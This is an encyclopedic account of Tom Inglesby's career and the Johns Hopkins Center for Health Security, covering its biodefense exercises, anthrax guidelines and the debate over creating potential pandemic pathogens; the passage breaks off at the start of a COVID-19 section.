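# The career of Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

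## From infectious disease training to biodefense, 1988–2003

Tom Inglesby is an American infectious disease physician who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research and policy group in Baltimore that works on epidemics and biological weapons. He joined it in 1998, the year it opened, and has led it since 2009. Between 2020 and 2022 he advised governments on COVID-19 and served for a time as White House testing coordinator. The Center has moved twice and changed its name at least three times.

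| Years | Inglesby's post | Name of the Center |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003 | Senior fellow, later deputy director | Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies (by 2002, "Strategies") |
| 2003–2009 | Deputy director | Center for Biosecurity of UPMC (the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center) |
| 2009 to the present | Director | Center for Biosecurity; from 2013 UPMC Center for Health Security; from 2017 Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |

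The names reflect a widening subject. Biodefense means preparing for and responding to attacks with disease-causing organisms or toxins. Biosecurity, in the usual American sense, covers policies to prevent and respond to any biological threat, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Health security means protecting the public from large health emergencies of any cause, especially epidemics. Much of the Center's public reputation comes from its tabletop exercises, in which officials or former officials play decision-makers responding to a scripted crisis.

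### Training and the turn to biodefense

Inglesby graduated from Georgetown University in 1988 and earned his medical degree from Columbia University in 1992. In *Thinking the Unthinkable*, a 2002 profile in Columbia Magazine, he traced his interest in infectious diseases to Harold Neu, who taught the subject at Columbia. Inglesby recalled that Neu gave each disease a story and took students from the microscope to the classroom and then to the bedsides of patients with tuberculosis, meningitis or pneumonia. After medical school, Inglesby went to Johns Hopkins Hospital for his residency and stayed for a fellowship in infectious diseases.

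In 1998, near the end of the fellowship, Inglesby attended a talk by Donald A. Henderson, the epidemiologist who had directed the World Health Organization's eradication of smallpox. Henderson described how an attacker might use biological weapons to start large outbreaks. Inglesby told Columbia Magazine that he thought he might be able to do something about the problem if he worked hard. John Bartlett, the chief of infectious diseases at the medical school, hired him straight out of the fellowship. Bartlett thought Inglesby had been headed for a career in hepatitis C before the talk.

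Henderson founded the Center the same year with Bartlett and Tara O'Toole, a physician who had recently served as an assistant secretary of energy. The Center's *Our History* describes it as the first nongovernmental organization to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. The timing owed much to events abroad. In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff recounts how revelations about secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, had added credibility to the view that the United States was dangerously exposed.

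Henderson called the likelihood of a smallpox attack small and based his argument on how catastrophic one would be. No one had ever carried out a mass biological attack of the kind he feared, so there was no record from which to estimate the odds or the damage. The Center's early work was largely an attempt to work around this lack of evidence, using fictional scenarios and expert consensus.

### The stadium scenario and the anthrax guidelines

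Inglesby's "Anthrax: A Possible Case History" appeared in the July–August 1999 issue of Emerging Infectious Diseases, a journal of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In this short piece of fiction, terrorists release anthrax spores upwind of a full football stadium in "Northeast", a city of two million. The cloud infects about 16,000 of the 74,000 fans and another 4,000 people in the districts downwind. No one notices until patients start arriving at emergency rooms, within two days. Of the 20,000 people infected, 4,000 die, most of them in the first ten days. The FBI finds no culprit, newspapers call the downwind area "the dead zone", and the story ends with a threat against five more cities.

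The same issue carried a smallpox scenario by O'Toole, also set in Northeast. *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999) states that only a terrorist with a rogue state's resources could obtain and use the virus. Much of the period's writing reflects the belief that a serious attacker would have a government's backing.

Between 1999 and 2002 the Center organized a series of six consensus statements in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other potential weapons. Inglesby led the first, *Anthrax as a Biological Weapon* (Inglesby, Henderson and colleagues, 1999), which was written for medical and public health professionals. Its working group had 21 members from universities, the military, government, public health and emergency management. The organizers searched the medical literature back to 1966, drafted recommendations, collected written comments from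 the members and revised the text until all of them could support it. Much of the advice was extrapolated from limited evidence, because attackers had seldom spread such agents through the air.

The panel told doctors who suspected inhalational anthrax, the form that begins in the lungs, to start antibiotics without waiting for laboratory confirmation. It recommended starting with ciprofloxacin and switching to penicillin or doxycycline if tests showed that the strain would respond. It advised treatment for 60 days, because spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, and recommended the same course for people who had breathed in spores but felt well. The panel saw no need to isolate patients, because inhalational anthrax does not spread from person to person. It also advised against vaccinating the general public before an attack.

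Doctors soon had to use this kind of advice. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases, half of them inhalational and half on the skin. Five people died, all with the inhalational form. Investigators recovered four envelopes, and 20 of the 22 patients had handled mail or been at sites where contaminated mail passed through. Columbia Magazine's suggestion that Inglesby had in a sense predicted the future is generous, because he had imagined an open-air release that infected 20,000 people, while the real attack spread through mail-sorting machines and infected about a thousandth as many. His scenario was closer on the confusion of officials and their failure to name a culprit quickly.

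Bartlett made a stronger claim for the *JAMA* statement, telling the magazine that the CDC guidelines on anthrax "all came out of that study" and that Inglesby's panel had written the government's road map. "All" is too strong, though the panel had plainly done useful work before the emergency. For people exposed to spores, CDC's *Use of Ciprofloxacin or Doxycycline for Postexposure Prophylaxis* (2001) recommended either drug as initial therapy, and the panel had already made ciprofloxacin its first choice. However, Public Citizen's *Statement* quotes a US Army handbook of September 1999 that recommended the same two drugs for the same purpose. For patients who were already sick, CDC went beyond the panel's 1999 advice and called for several antibiotics together. According to CIDRAP's *In report on anthrax probe, CDC recommends multidrug treatment*, the agency designed these recommendations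 specifically for this attack. CDC in turn influenced the panel's revised statement, *Anthrax as a Biological Weapon, 2002*, published the following May. The working group had grown to 23, and the senior CDC officials Julie Gerberding and James Hughes were among the statement's authors.

### Dark Winter

By then Inglesby had also helped stage Dark Winter, the best-known biodefense exercise of the period, at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, on June 22–23, 2001. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the idea came from John Hamre, head of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. O'Toole and Inglesby designed and wrote the exercise with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a nonprofit research institute. A terrorism-prevention institute in Oklahoma City paid for it.

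The players acted as the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and James Woolsey played the director of central intelligence, a job he had once held. Frank Keating, the sitting governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference. Inglesby played a special assistant to the health secretary and gave the opening briefing on smallpox. He told the council that the disease had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before its eradication, that at least 30 percent of those who caught it would die, and that doctors had no treatment. Routine vaccination had stopped in 1972, which left an estimated 80 percent of Americans susceptible.

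Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the script for the exercise, covers three meetings over two weeks of imaginary time.

| Date in the script | Reported cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2002 | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected, in three states | None reported | 12 million doses |
| December 15 | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
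| December 22 | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000 | None |

Vaccine supply was the central problem from the first evening. O'Toole, playing the deputy health secretary, presented three ways to use the 12 million doses. The most sparing was ring vaccination, in which health workers find and vaccinate only the contacts of each patient. It would leave 8.9 million doses. The most generous would vaccinate three whole cities, send a supply to every state and leave 1.4 million. The players chose ring vaccination, but as cases rose, political pressure pushed them toward wider vaccination, and within a week they had used almost all the doses.

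The rest of the script follows from the shortage. Hospitals lose staff to fear, crowds riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia, and Texas stops traffic from Oklahoma. When the players argued over whether the president could take command of the states' National Guard, the player acting as attorney general said the question "got settled at Appomattox", where the Civil War ended. At the last meeting, O'Toole showed a projection, described in her notes as "highly speculative", of three million cases and one million deaths by early February. The exercise ended with new vaccine still at least four weeks away.

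*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) drew its lessons from what the players said and decided. Senior leaders did not know what a biological attack would look like or what options they had, and they depended on medical advice that the system could not supply quickly. Without enough vaccine, they were left with coercive measures. Federal and state priorities conflicted. The outbreak could end only if the public cooperated, so leaders needed public trust more than quarantine powers.

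The organizers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and Tom Ridge, who ran homeland security, on the findings, and several players testified before Congress. The Center's official history calls the exercise "highly influential" in the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. But the government had already decided to buy vaccine, since one of Inglesby's slides in the exercise script lists a CDC contract for 40 million doses, with first deliveries due in 2004. Officials later accelerated the order, and Miller soon reported in *A Smallpox Shot in the Dark* that they had negotiated enough for everyone in the country. September 11 and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and these changes. Inglesby gave a more careful account than the Center's in a news feature that History News Network reposted, crediting the Center's exercises together with the fresh memory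 of the 2001 attacks.

### The dispute over the infection rate

The outcome of Dark Winter depended on how many people each patient infected, which the designers set at 10. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) lists their assumptions: an attack that infects 3,000 people, a population with 20 percent immunity, and a transmission rate drawn from 34 outbreaks that travelers brought into Europe between 1958 and 1973.

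CDC's own modelers, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), used a much lower figure of 3 new infections per case in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. The difference compounds with each round of spread. If 3,000 people catch smallpox in the attack and each case infects R others, the nth round produces 3,000 × Rⁿ new cases.

| | R = 10 (Dark Winter) | R = 3 (Meltzer and colleagues) |
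|---|---|---|
| Infected in the attack | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| First round of spread | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Second round | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| Third round | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |
| Total | 3,333,000 | 120,000 |

By the third round the higher rate gives 37 times as many new cases. Neither column allows for vaccination, isolation or people staying home. The difference also affects the vaccine shortage that drove the plot. The script allows 100 contacts for each patient. At the lower rate, 120,000 patients would have 12 million contacts, equal to the entire American vaccine stock in the exercise. At the higher rate they would have 333 million, more than the population of the country. Real campaigns usually vaccinate many people besides patients' contacts (New York vaccinated more than six million people in 1947 over a handful of cases), so the crisis would still have been hard at the lower rate, but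 it might have been winnable.

Several critics thought 10 was too high. J. Michael Lane, who had run CDC's smallpox eradication program, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people. Patients become contagious only once they have symptoms, and by then most feel too ill to leave their beds. Lane called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate the sick "totally unrealistic". The columnist Steven Milloy, in Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, used the CDC model to argue that Dark Winter was feeding hysteria. The historical record mostly supports the critics on the average. Across 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, the median was two new infections per initial case, though the range was 0 to 38.

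O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who helped design the exercise, argued that few Americans still had immunity and that doctors who had never seen smallpox would be slow to recognize it. They considered 10 new infections per patient a conservative figure for the period before health authorities stepped in, and a lower one too optimistic to plan on. HealthDay's *Predicting a Potential Terrorist Threat* offers some outside support, reporting researchers' estimate that the first patients might infect up to 12 people each, falling to 6 once the authorities understood what they faced. Years later, in Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*, Larsen said the rate was irrelevant to an exercise meant to test preparedness. He also said it had been 3, which cannot be right, since the projected cases in the script multiply by ten in each generation.

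The designers' argument is strongest for the first round of infections, when nobody knows that smallpox is back. It is much weaker for the second and third rounds, after schools have closed and every doctor in the country is looking for the rash. Those later rounds account for nearly all of the three million cases.

Lakoff writes that the designers modeled the scenario on the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because its rate of spread would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. He adds that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster. O'Toole and colleagues let the players' decisions alter the scenario where possible, but 12 million doses of vaccine and tenfold growth left little room for this. The three million cases were therefore more an input to the exercise than a finding, though Dark Winter could still show officials where they lacked plans.

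Barrett, an anthropologist, objected instead that the players heard about Iraq and troop deployments but almost nothing about why smallpox had spread in one part of Yugoslavia and died out in others, which is what a government trying to stop an outbreak would most want to know. Kosovo had 5 percent of the country's people and 71 percent of the cases. Its Albanian majority had long faced discrimination and had poor clinics and roads, and some surveys found that up to 30 percent of villagers were unvaccinated. The man who brought the virus home infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus and no one in his household of 21.

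### The Senate testimony and the anthrax case

In April 2002 Inglesby, by then deputy director of the Center, testified before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. He asked for closer ties between hospitals and public health agencies, faster ways for doctors to share information, regular drills, clear communication with the public, and a standing process at the CDC for settling urgent scientific questions, such as who should receive the anthrax vaccine. He also wanted a long research program on drugs and vaccines, and he wanted scientists to help prevent the development of new weapons.

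Inglesby told the senators that the anthrax letters were a prologue and that the biotechnology behind such weapons "will become far more powerful, more available and less expensive". He expected advances in engineering and computing, and money from the capital markets, to drive biology forward quickly. He said that published work already contained disturbing knowledge about how to alter viruses and bacteria, and that governments should prepare for the future of these weapons and not only for more anthrax. He gave no dates or probabilities for this trend, and he told Columbia Magazine the same year that nobody could estimate the likelihood of another attack.

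He was less perceptive about the attack that had just happened. According to the same profile, he thought it unlikely that one person had done everything from acquiring the strain to sending the letters, though he did not rule it out. Many people in the field would have agreed. A memo in the Dark Winter script had put the chance of a domestic smallpox attacker without a state sponsor at "virtually zero", but it described anthrax as within reach of a sophisticated domestic group.

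The FBI and the Justice Department reached the opposite conclusion when they closed the case in 2010, holding that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the spores having come from a flask that Ivins kept, but concluded that the science alone could not establish their origin. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill it had taken to prepare the spores, the question on which Inglesby had based his doubt.

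## Leading the Center in Pittsburgh and back at Johns Hopkins, 2003–2019

### The move to Pittsburgh

In September 2003 O'Toole and Inglesby announced that they were moving the Center from Johns Hopkins to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital system in western Pennsylvania. All 20 staff left Hopkins on November 1. Bhansali (2003), in *Hopkins Biodefense Center staff leaves for University of Pittsburgh*, called the decision "surprising and somewhat unprecedented". The Center kept its headquarters in Baltimore and had other offices in Pittsburgh and Washington.

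Money was one reason for the move to Pittsburgh. In CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003), the Center's leaders said they had received an "unsolicited proposal" from UPMC, which had set up a "generous endowment" for them. They also said the Center needed to at least double in size to keep its lead in the field. Russo called the offer lucrative in *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center*.

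The other reason was access to hospitals. The group had spent five years writing advice for doctors and health departments and now wanted to test it. In the announcement by UPMC (2003), Henderson said that the system's 20 hospitals and 37,000 employees made it the ideal place to design and try out plans that other cities could copy. He was blunter about Hopkins in University Times' *Bioterrorism* (2003), an article in his new university's newspaper. He said that Hopkins's hospitals had not taken the threat seriously, that Hopkins was doing nothing with the state health department, and that its leaders "were unhappy" when his group told them how far behind they were. A Hopkins spokesman told Bhansali that the School of Public Health had been discussing for over a year how to bring its biodefense work together, and the school announced a new institute for this purpose in the same week.

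The Center never grew as much as its leaders had hoped. It had 20 full-time and eight part-time staff members, according to Inglesby's faculty page from about 2017.

### From deputy to director

Inglesby spent six years in the new organization as deputy director and chief operating officer. In 2005 the Center staged Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state facing a smallpox attack. In 2006 he co-wrote a paper on controlling pandemic influenza that became contentious during COVID-19.

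In November 2009 O'Toole joined the Department of Homeland Security as under secretary for science and technology, and UPMC made Inglesby director and chief executive. He was already advising Maryland's governor on the H1N1 influenza pandemic. In the Pitt Chronicle article *Thomas V. Inglesby Named Director of UPMC Center for Biosecurity*, he listed three priorities: a better national response to H1N1, strategies for the changing threat from biological weapons, and partnerships with other countries.

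Much of the Center's work over the next few years was for government. The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2015-2016* lists 15 funders and partners, seven of them US government bodies. Center staff helped Togo and Benin secure their laboratories, assessed Taiwan's readiness for epidemics, and ran private talks on biosecurity between the United States and three Southeast Asian countries. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Inglesby and three colleagues argued in the Center's journal, now called *Health Security*, that travel bans would increase the damage. Inglesby edits the journal. He also chaired the board of outside scientists that advises the CDC's preparedness office, and still held that post in 2018.

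### The case against creating new pandemic pathogens

Inglesby's most disputed work as director concerned laboratory experiments. In 2011 two research groups, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people in influenza research. H5N1 has killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but spreads poorly from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how the researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in January 2012, extended it, and ended it after a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible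 in mammals.

Inglesby defended the pause that December with Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). They supported nearly all research on dangerous microbes and objected only to creating potential pandemic pathogens, new microbes that would probably be both virulent and easily transmitted among people. The pause had affected 18 projects, while the National Institutes of Health was funding more than 250 on influenza and coronaviruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the usual term, "gain of function", was misleading because it also covers harmless work.

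Both sides had argued for two years mostly without numbers, so Lipsitch and Inglesby offered a sample calculation for transmissible bird flu. It multiplies the chance of an accident by the number of people it would kill.

They began with the rate of infection among workers in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest level of containment. For this they used federal records of work with the most closely regulated pathogens and figures from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) for its own laboratories. They then considered the chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could stop, which a simulation had put at about 10 to 20 percent and simpler models at 5 to 60 percent.

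| Step | Federal records | NIAID laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Infections observed | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | 3 in 634,500 hours of work |
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% per laboratory-year | 1% per full-time worker-year |
| Chance that it spreads worldwide | 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Chance of causing a pandemic | 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year | 0.05–0.6% per worker-year |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year | 10,000 to over 10 million per worker-year |

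To estimate deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's seven billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. They put the total at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a slip, because 1 percent of 24 percent of seven billion is about 17 million, and only that number leads to their final minimum of roughly 2,000. Expected deaths are an average over many years. In almost all of those years nobody would die, but very rarely millions would.

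Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that the result might be too high, because many of these laboratories take extra precautions and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. The result might also be too low, because other countries may have weaker standards and the federal count of laboratories included some that worked at other safety levels.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also disputed supporters' claim that the research was useful because it revealed which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. They argued that the same mutation can have different effects in different strains, and that nobody had ever identified a pandemic influenza strain before it caused a pandemic. They wanted funders to compare these experiments with other uses of the money, such as work on vaccines or surveillance. They did not ask for a permanent ban on everything the pause covered, but they thought the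 balance was "evidently unfavorable" for experiments that made bird flu more transmissible.

### Fouchier's reply

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that the estimate ignored how his laboratory worked. His staff handled the virus inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals, and received a vaccine against the strain they studied. None of the infections in the federal records involved a virus, so he started from a lower rate and reduced it for each precaution.

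| Fouchier's step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections on record | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 worker-years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per worker-year |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | Divide by 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination | Multiply by 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | Multiply by 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance of onward spread, starting from 5–60% | Divide by 100 for reduced shedding of virus, 100 for quarantine and 2 for weaker transmission | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
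| Infection followed by onward spread | Multiply the last two results | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹² |

With ten workers, even the higher figure means one such event in 33 billion years. Fouchier called the risk negligible, noting that the Earth is only about five billion years old. He added that natural influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next pandemic was far more likely to be natural.

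Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed almost every step of Fouchier's calculation. The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is close to zero, because by the usual statistical rule it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 percent, not far below their own 0.2 percent. They called the factors of 10 for safety measures and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. The clinical evidence suggested to them that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also argued that Fouchier was counting some of the protection twice, because many workers in the federal records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

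They also pointed to three recent accidents at the CDC, in which staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, thinking it was safe. The secure laboratory's precautions could not protect people in the laboratories that received the material. Inglesby later served on an outside group that reviewed laboratory safety at the CDC and other federal health agencies.

Fouchier's final number is not credible, although his precautions were real and a general estimate for level 3 laboratories probably overstates the risk in his. Three of his round factors (10, 100 and 100) reduce the risk 100,000-fold, and without them his 33 billion years would shrink to 330,000. He also multiplied the safeguards as though each would fail independently, but a single unnoticed infection would defeat both the antiviral drugs and the quarantine. Applying his full factor of 10 for his laboratory and Lipsitch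 and Inglesby's factor of five to eight for treated workers reduces their lowest estimate from 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year to between 25 and 40, which is still a great deal for one laboratory. This calculation assumes that the virus could spread among people, which nobody knew.

Fouchier now argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in humans, but he had once described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if the ferret results did not carry over to people, the experiments were also less useful for predicting pandemics. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

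According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended lifting the pause once a system of oversight was in place, and the Department of Health and Human Services did so in December 2017. Under the new framework, the department reviewed proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens case by case before funding them. This partly met Lipsitch and Inglesby's request for a review of each experiment, but they remained dissatisfied with how it worked. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) called for the government to publish its reviews in advance, require approval from senior officials, and seek common rules with other countries.

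### Estimating deliberate misuse

The 2014 calculation covered only accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby also wanted experts to estimate the risks that someone would steal an altered virus or recreate one from published methods. They stressed that published methods stay available forever, so an estimate had to consider what people might be able to do in the future.

Inglesby returned to the subject in 2015 in a paper with David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. They asked how likely it was that someone would deliberately use biological agents to cause widespread harm. They did not determine the likelihood, but they urged scientists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously. In the same year the Center surveyed experts on the likelihood of a biological attack, and Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) notes that the experts disagreed considerably.

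By 2018 Inglesby had grown wary of forecasts of biological attacks. He recalled in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The careers and policies that can prevent global catastrophic biological risks*, that people had predicted a 50 percent chance of an attack by 2010, but none occurred. He said experts could judge which skills an attack would require and roughly how many people had them, but not what those people intended. His numerical argument against risky research is therefore stronger for accidents, which leave records, than for terrorism.

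### Return to Johns Hopkins and new funding

Henderson died in 2016, and in January 2017 the Center returned to the School of Public Health at Johns Hopkins, which it had left in 2003. Inglesby remained director. His faculty page lists him as director "since 2016", but he led the Center before then, having signed its reports as director while it was at UPMC. The date probably refers to his appointment by Hopkins, though the page also lists him on the Pittsburgh faculty until January 16, 2017.

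The Center lost its unrestricted money from UPMC when it moved, but it soon had a larger source. In January 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded it $16 million over three years. Their contact dated back to at least 2013, when GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which the foundation grew, consulted Inglesby about biosecurity as a cause for donors, according to its *Tom Inglesby, M.D., Chief Executive Officer and Director* (2013). In the Center's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017), Inglesby said the grant would have "a transformative impact".

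Open Philanthropy expected the Center's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The increase was smaller than the grant because some of the money replaced other income. About $1.3 million a year made up for part of the lost UPMC funding, and another $1.5 million let staff stop taking on projects they considered less important. The rest paid for new staff, including a communications director, and for the direct costs of projects.

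The foundation considered the Center the leading American think tank in its field. It thought the Center had influenced policy strongly in the late 1990s and early 2000s but saw "less clear evidence of policy impact in recent years". It blamed tight funding, reliance on government contracts and declining official interest in biosecurity, and it hoped the grant would allow the Center to speak more candidly. The foundation had not examined the Center's record exhaustively, and the Center's staff reviewed the foundation's account before publication, so the account is an informed opinion from a sympathetic source. The grant also made the Center dependent on the foundation, because it would supply about $5.3 million a year, two-thirds of the enlarged budget.

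The foundation awarded another grant of about $20.2 million over three years in 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, and one of $10 million over three years in 2023. With the earlier grant, the total is about $46 million.

### Global catastrophic biological risk

Open Philanthropy was most interested in the worst possible epidemics, and the Center planned to spend about a third of its staff time and funds on them. In 2017 Inglesby and 12 colleagues published a working definition of global catastrophic biological risk. It covers sudden, extraordinary disasters, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, that governments and the private sector together could not control. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it includes events far short of human extinction.

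In the 2018 interview, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that could do the most good, pressed Inglesby to rank these risks above ordinary epidemics. Inglesby agreed that they deserved more money and study but did not want them to become a separate field. He thought catastrophic epidemics would probably grow out of what he called the "frothy ocean" of everyday infectious disease, and that doctors would fight them with the same hospitals, vaccines and tests. He had also seen programs built for a single scenario decay when it did not occur. He thought specialists who dismissed everyone else's work would antagonize the biologists they most needed, since leading scientists are the first to know what is happening in other laboratories.

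Wiblin replied that human-caused pandemics might soon far outweigh natural ones, in which case newcomers should work on narrow subjects such as regulating dangerous experiments. Inglesby did not fully accept this. Although natural epidemics had never brought humanity close to extinction, he doubted that the past was a reliable guide now that people lived in cities of 20 or 30 million, crossed the world in a day or so, and kept huge numbers of farm animals.

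His argument is stronger for response than for prevention. Hospitals need beds and drugs whatever the origin of an epidemic, but a clinic that treats dengue does little to stop someone from building a virus. Inglesby partly conceded this, saying that treaties on biological weapons, codes of conduct for scientists and rules for certain experiments were not a perfect fit for people who work on natural disease.

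In 2018, Inglesby still thought natural epidemics were the more probable danger, but he expected the balance to shift. He said that work that would once have earned a doctorate or even a major prize was moving down to college or high school level because companies could package it in kits. The result would be "much more power in the hands of much less skilled people". This differed considerably from the Center's early years, when O'Toole assumed in her smallpox scenario that only terrorists with a state's resources could mount an attack. As in his 2002 Senate testimony, Inglesby gave no dates or measurements.

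Inglesby had a more immediate worry that Congress would let funding for the Global Health Security Agenda lapse as memories of Ebola faded. A group of countries had started the agenda in 2014 to help poorer nations detect and stop epidemics, after only a third of the world's governments reported that they could meet their existing commitments. The United States had promised $1 billion over five years.

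### Clade X

On May 15, 2018, a month after the interview appeared, the Center staged Clade X, its largest exercise on a catastrophic pandemic. The exercise followed the pattern of Dark Winter. Ten prominent people from national security and public health played American leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings in Washington. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018), the scenario opened with outbreaks of a new respiratory disease in Germany and Venezuela. The players later learned that a fringe group had engineered the virus.

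Smallpox was a familiar disease with an existing vaccine, but this time the players had neither a vaccine nor an effective drug, as Sun (2018) reported in *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*. The designers made the virus only moderately contagious and moderately lethal, which avoided the objection critics had raised to Dark Winter's infection rate. By the end of the day, 20 months had passed in the scenario and 150 million people had died. Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation* adds the designers' projection that deaths could reach 900 million, more than a tenth of humanity, if attempts to make a vaccine kept failing.

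These totals, like the three million smallpox cases, were assumptions, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* now states that the model's inputs were fictional. The Center used the exercise to present six policy goals, the first of which was the ability to produce new vaccines and drugs quickly. NTI's *Risky Business* reprints them. Inglesby later led a version of the exercise for current and former members of Congress, including Ami Bera, Susan Brooks and Kelly Ayotte, at an event organized by CSIS, the think tank whose head had first suggested Dark Winter.

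## COVID-19 adviser and White House testing coordinator, 2020–2022

### Event 201

On October 18, 2019, about ten weeks before China reported the first cluster of COVID-19, the Center, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation hosted a coronavirus pandemic exercise called Event 201 at the Pierre hotel in New York. Open Philanthropy paid for it. The Center's *Event 201* explains that the world has roughly 200 epidemics a year, and a severe pandemic would be the next event. Eric Toner, a physician at the Center, led the exercise team, which included Inglesby.

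In Dark Winter and Clade X, the players had acted as members of the National Security Council. This time 15 leaders from business, government and public health formed a "Pandemic Emergency Board". They included George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency; Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA; and executives from Marriott, UPS and Lufthansa. According to Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*, the board had to deal with shortages of drugs and vaccines, limits on trade and travel, economic damage, and public communication.

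*Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) describes the fictional virus as similar to SARS. The virus spread from pig farms in Brazil to every country, and it killed 65 million people in the designers' model. RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario* ends with the pandemic slowing only because fewer people were left to infect. It would continue until the world had a vaccine or 80 to 90 percent of humanity had been exposed.

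The three hosts published seven recommendations on January 17, 2020, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response*. They wanted governments and companies to enlarge international stockpiles, keep travel and trade going, prepare to counter false information, and agree in advance on how to use corporate resources. They also wanted governments to pay for extra capacity to make vaccines, treatments and tests. Two years later, Inglesby had to deal with a shortage of tests.

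By then a real coronavirus was spreading in China, and people were asking whether the exercise had predicted it. The Center replied on January 24, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that it had made no prediction, that its model's inputs were "not similar" to the new virus, and that it did not expect 65 million deaths. Some people online alleged that the hosts had planned the pandemic, but the exercise is no evidence of that. The hosts had streamed it live, the Center had been staging fictional epidemics since 2001, and a coronavirus was an obvious choice after SARS and MERS. Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) drew a more reasonable lesson, that scientists had long warned of a pandemic of this general kind.

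### Advice from outside government

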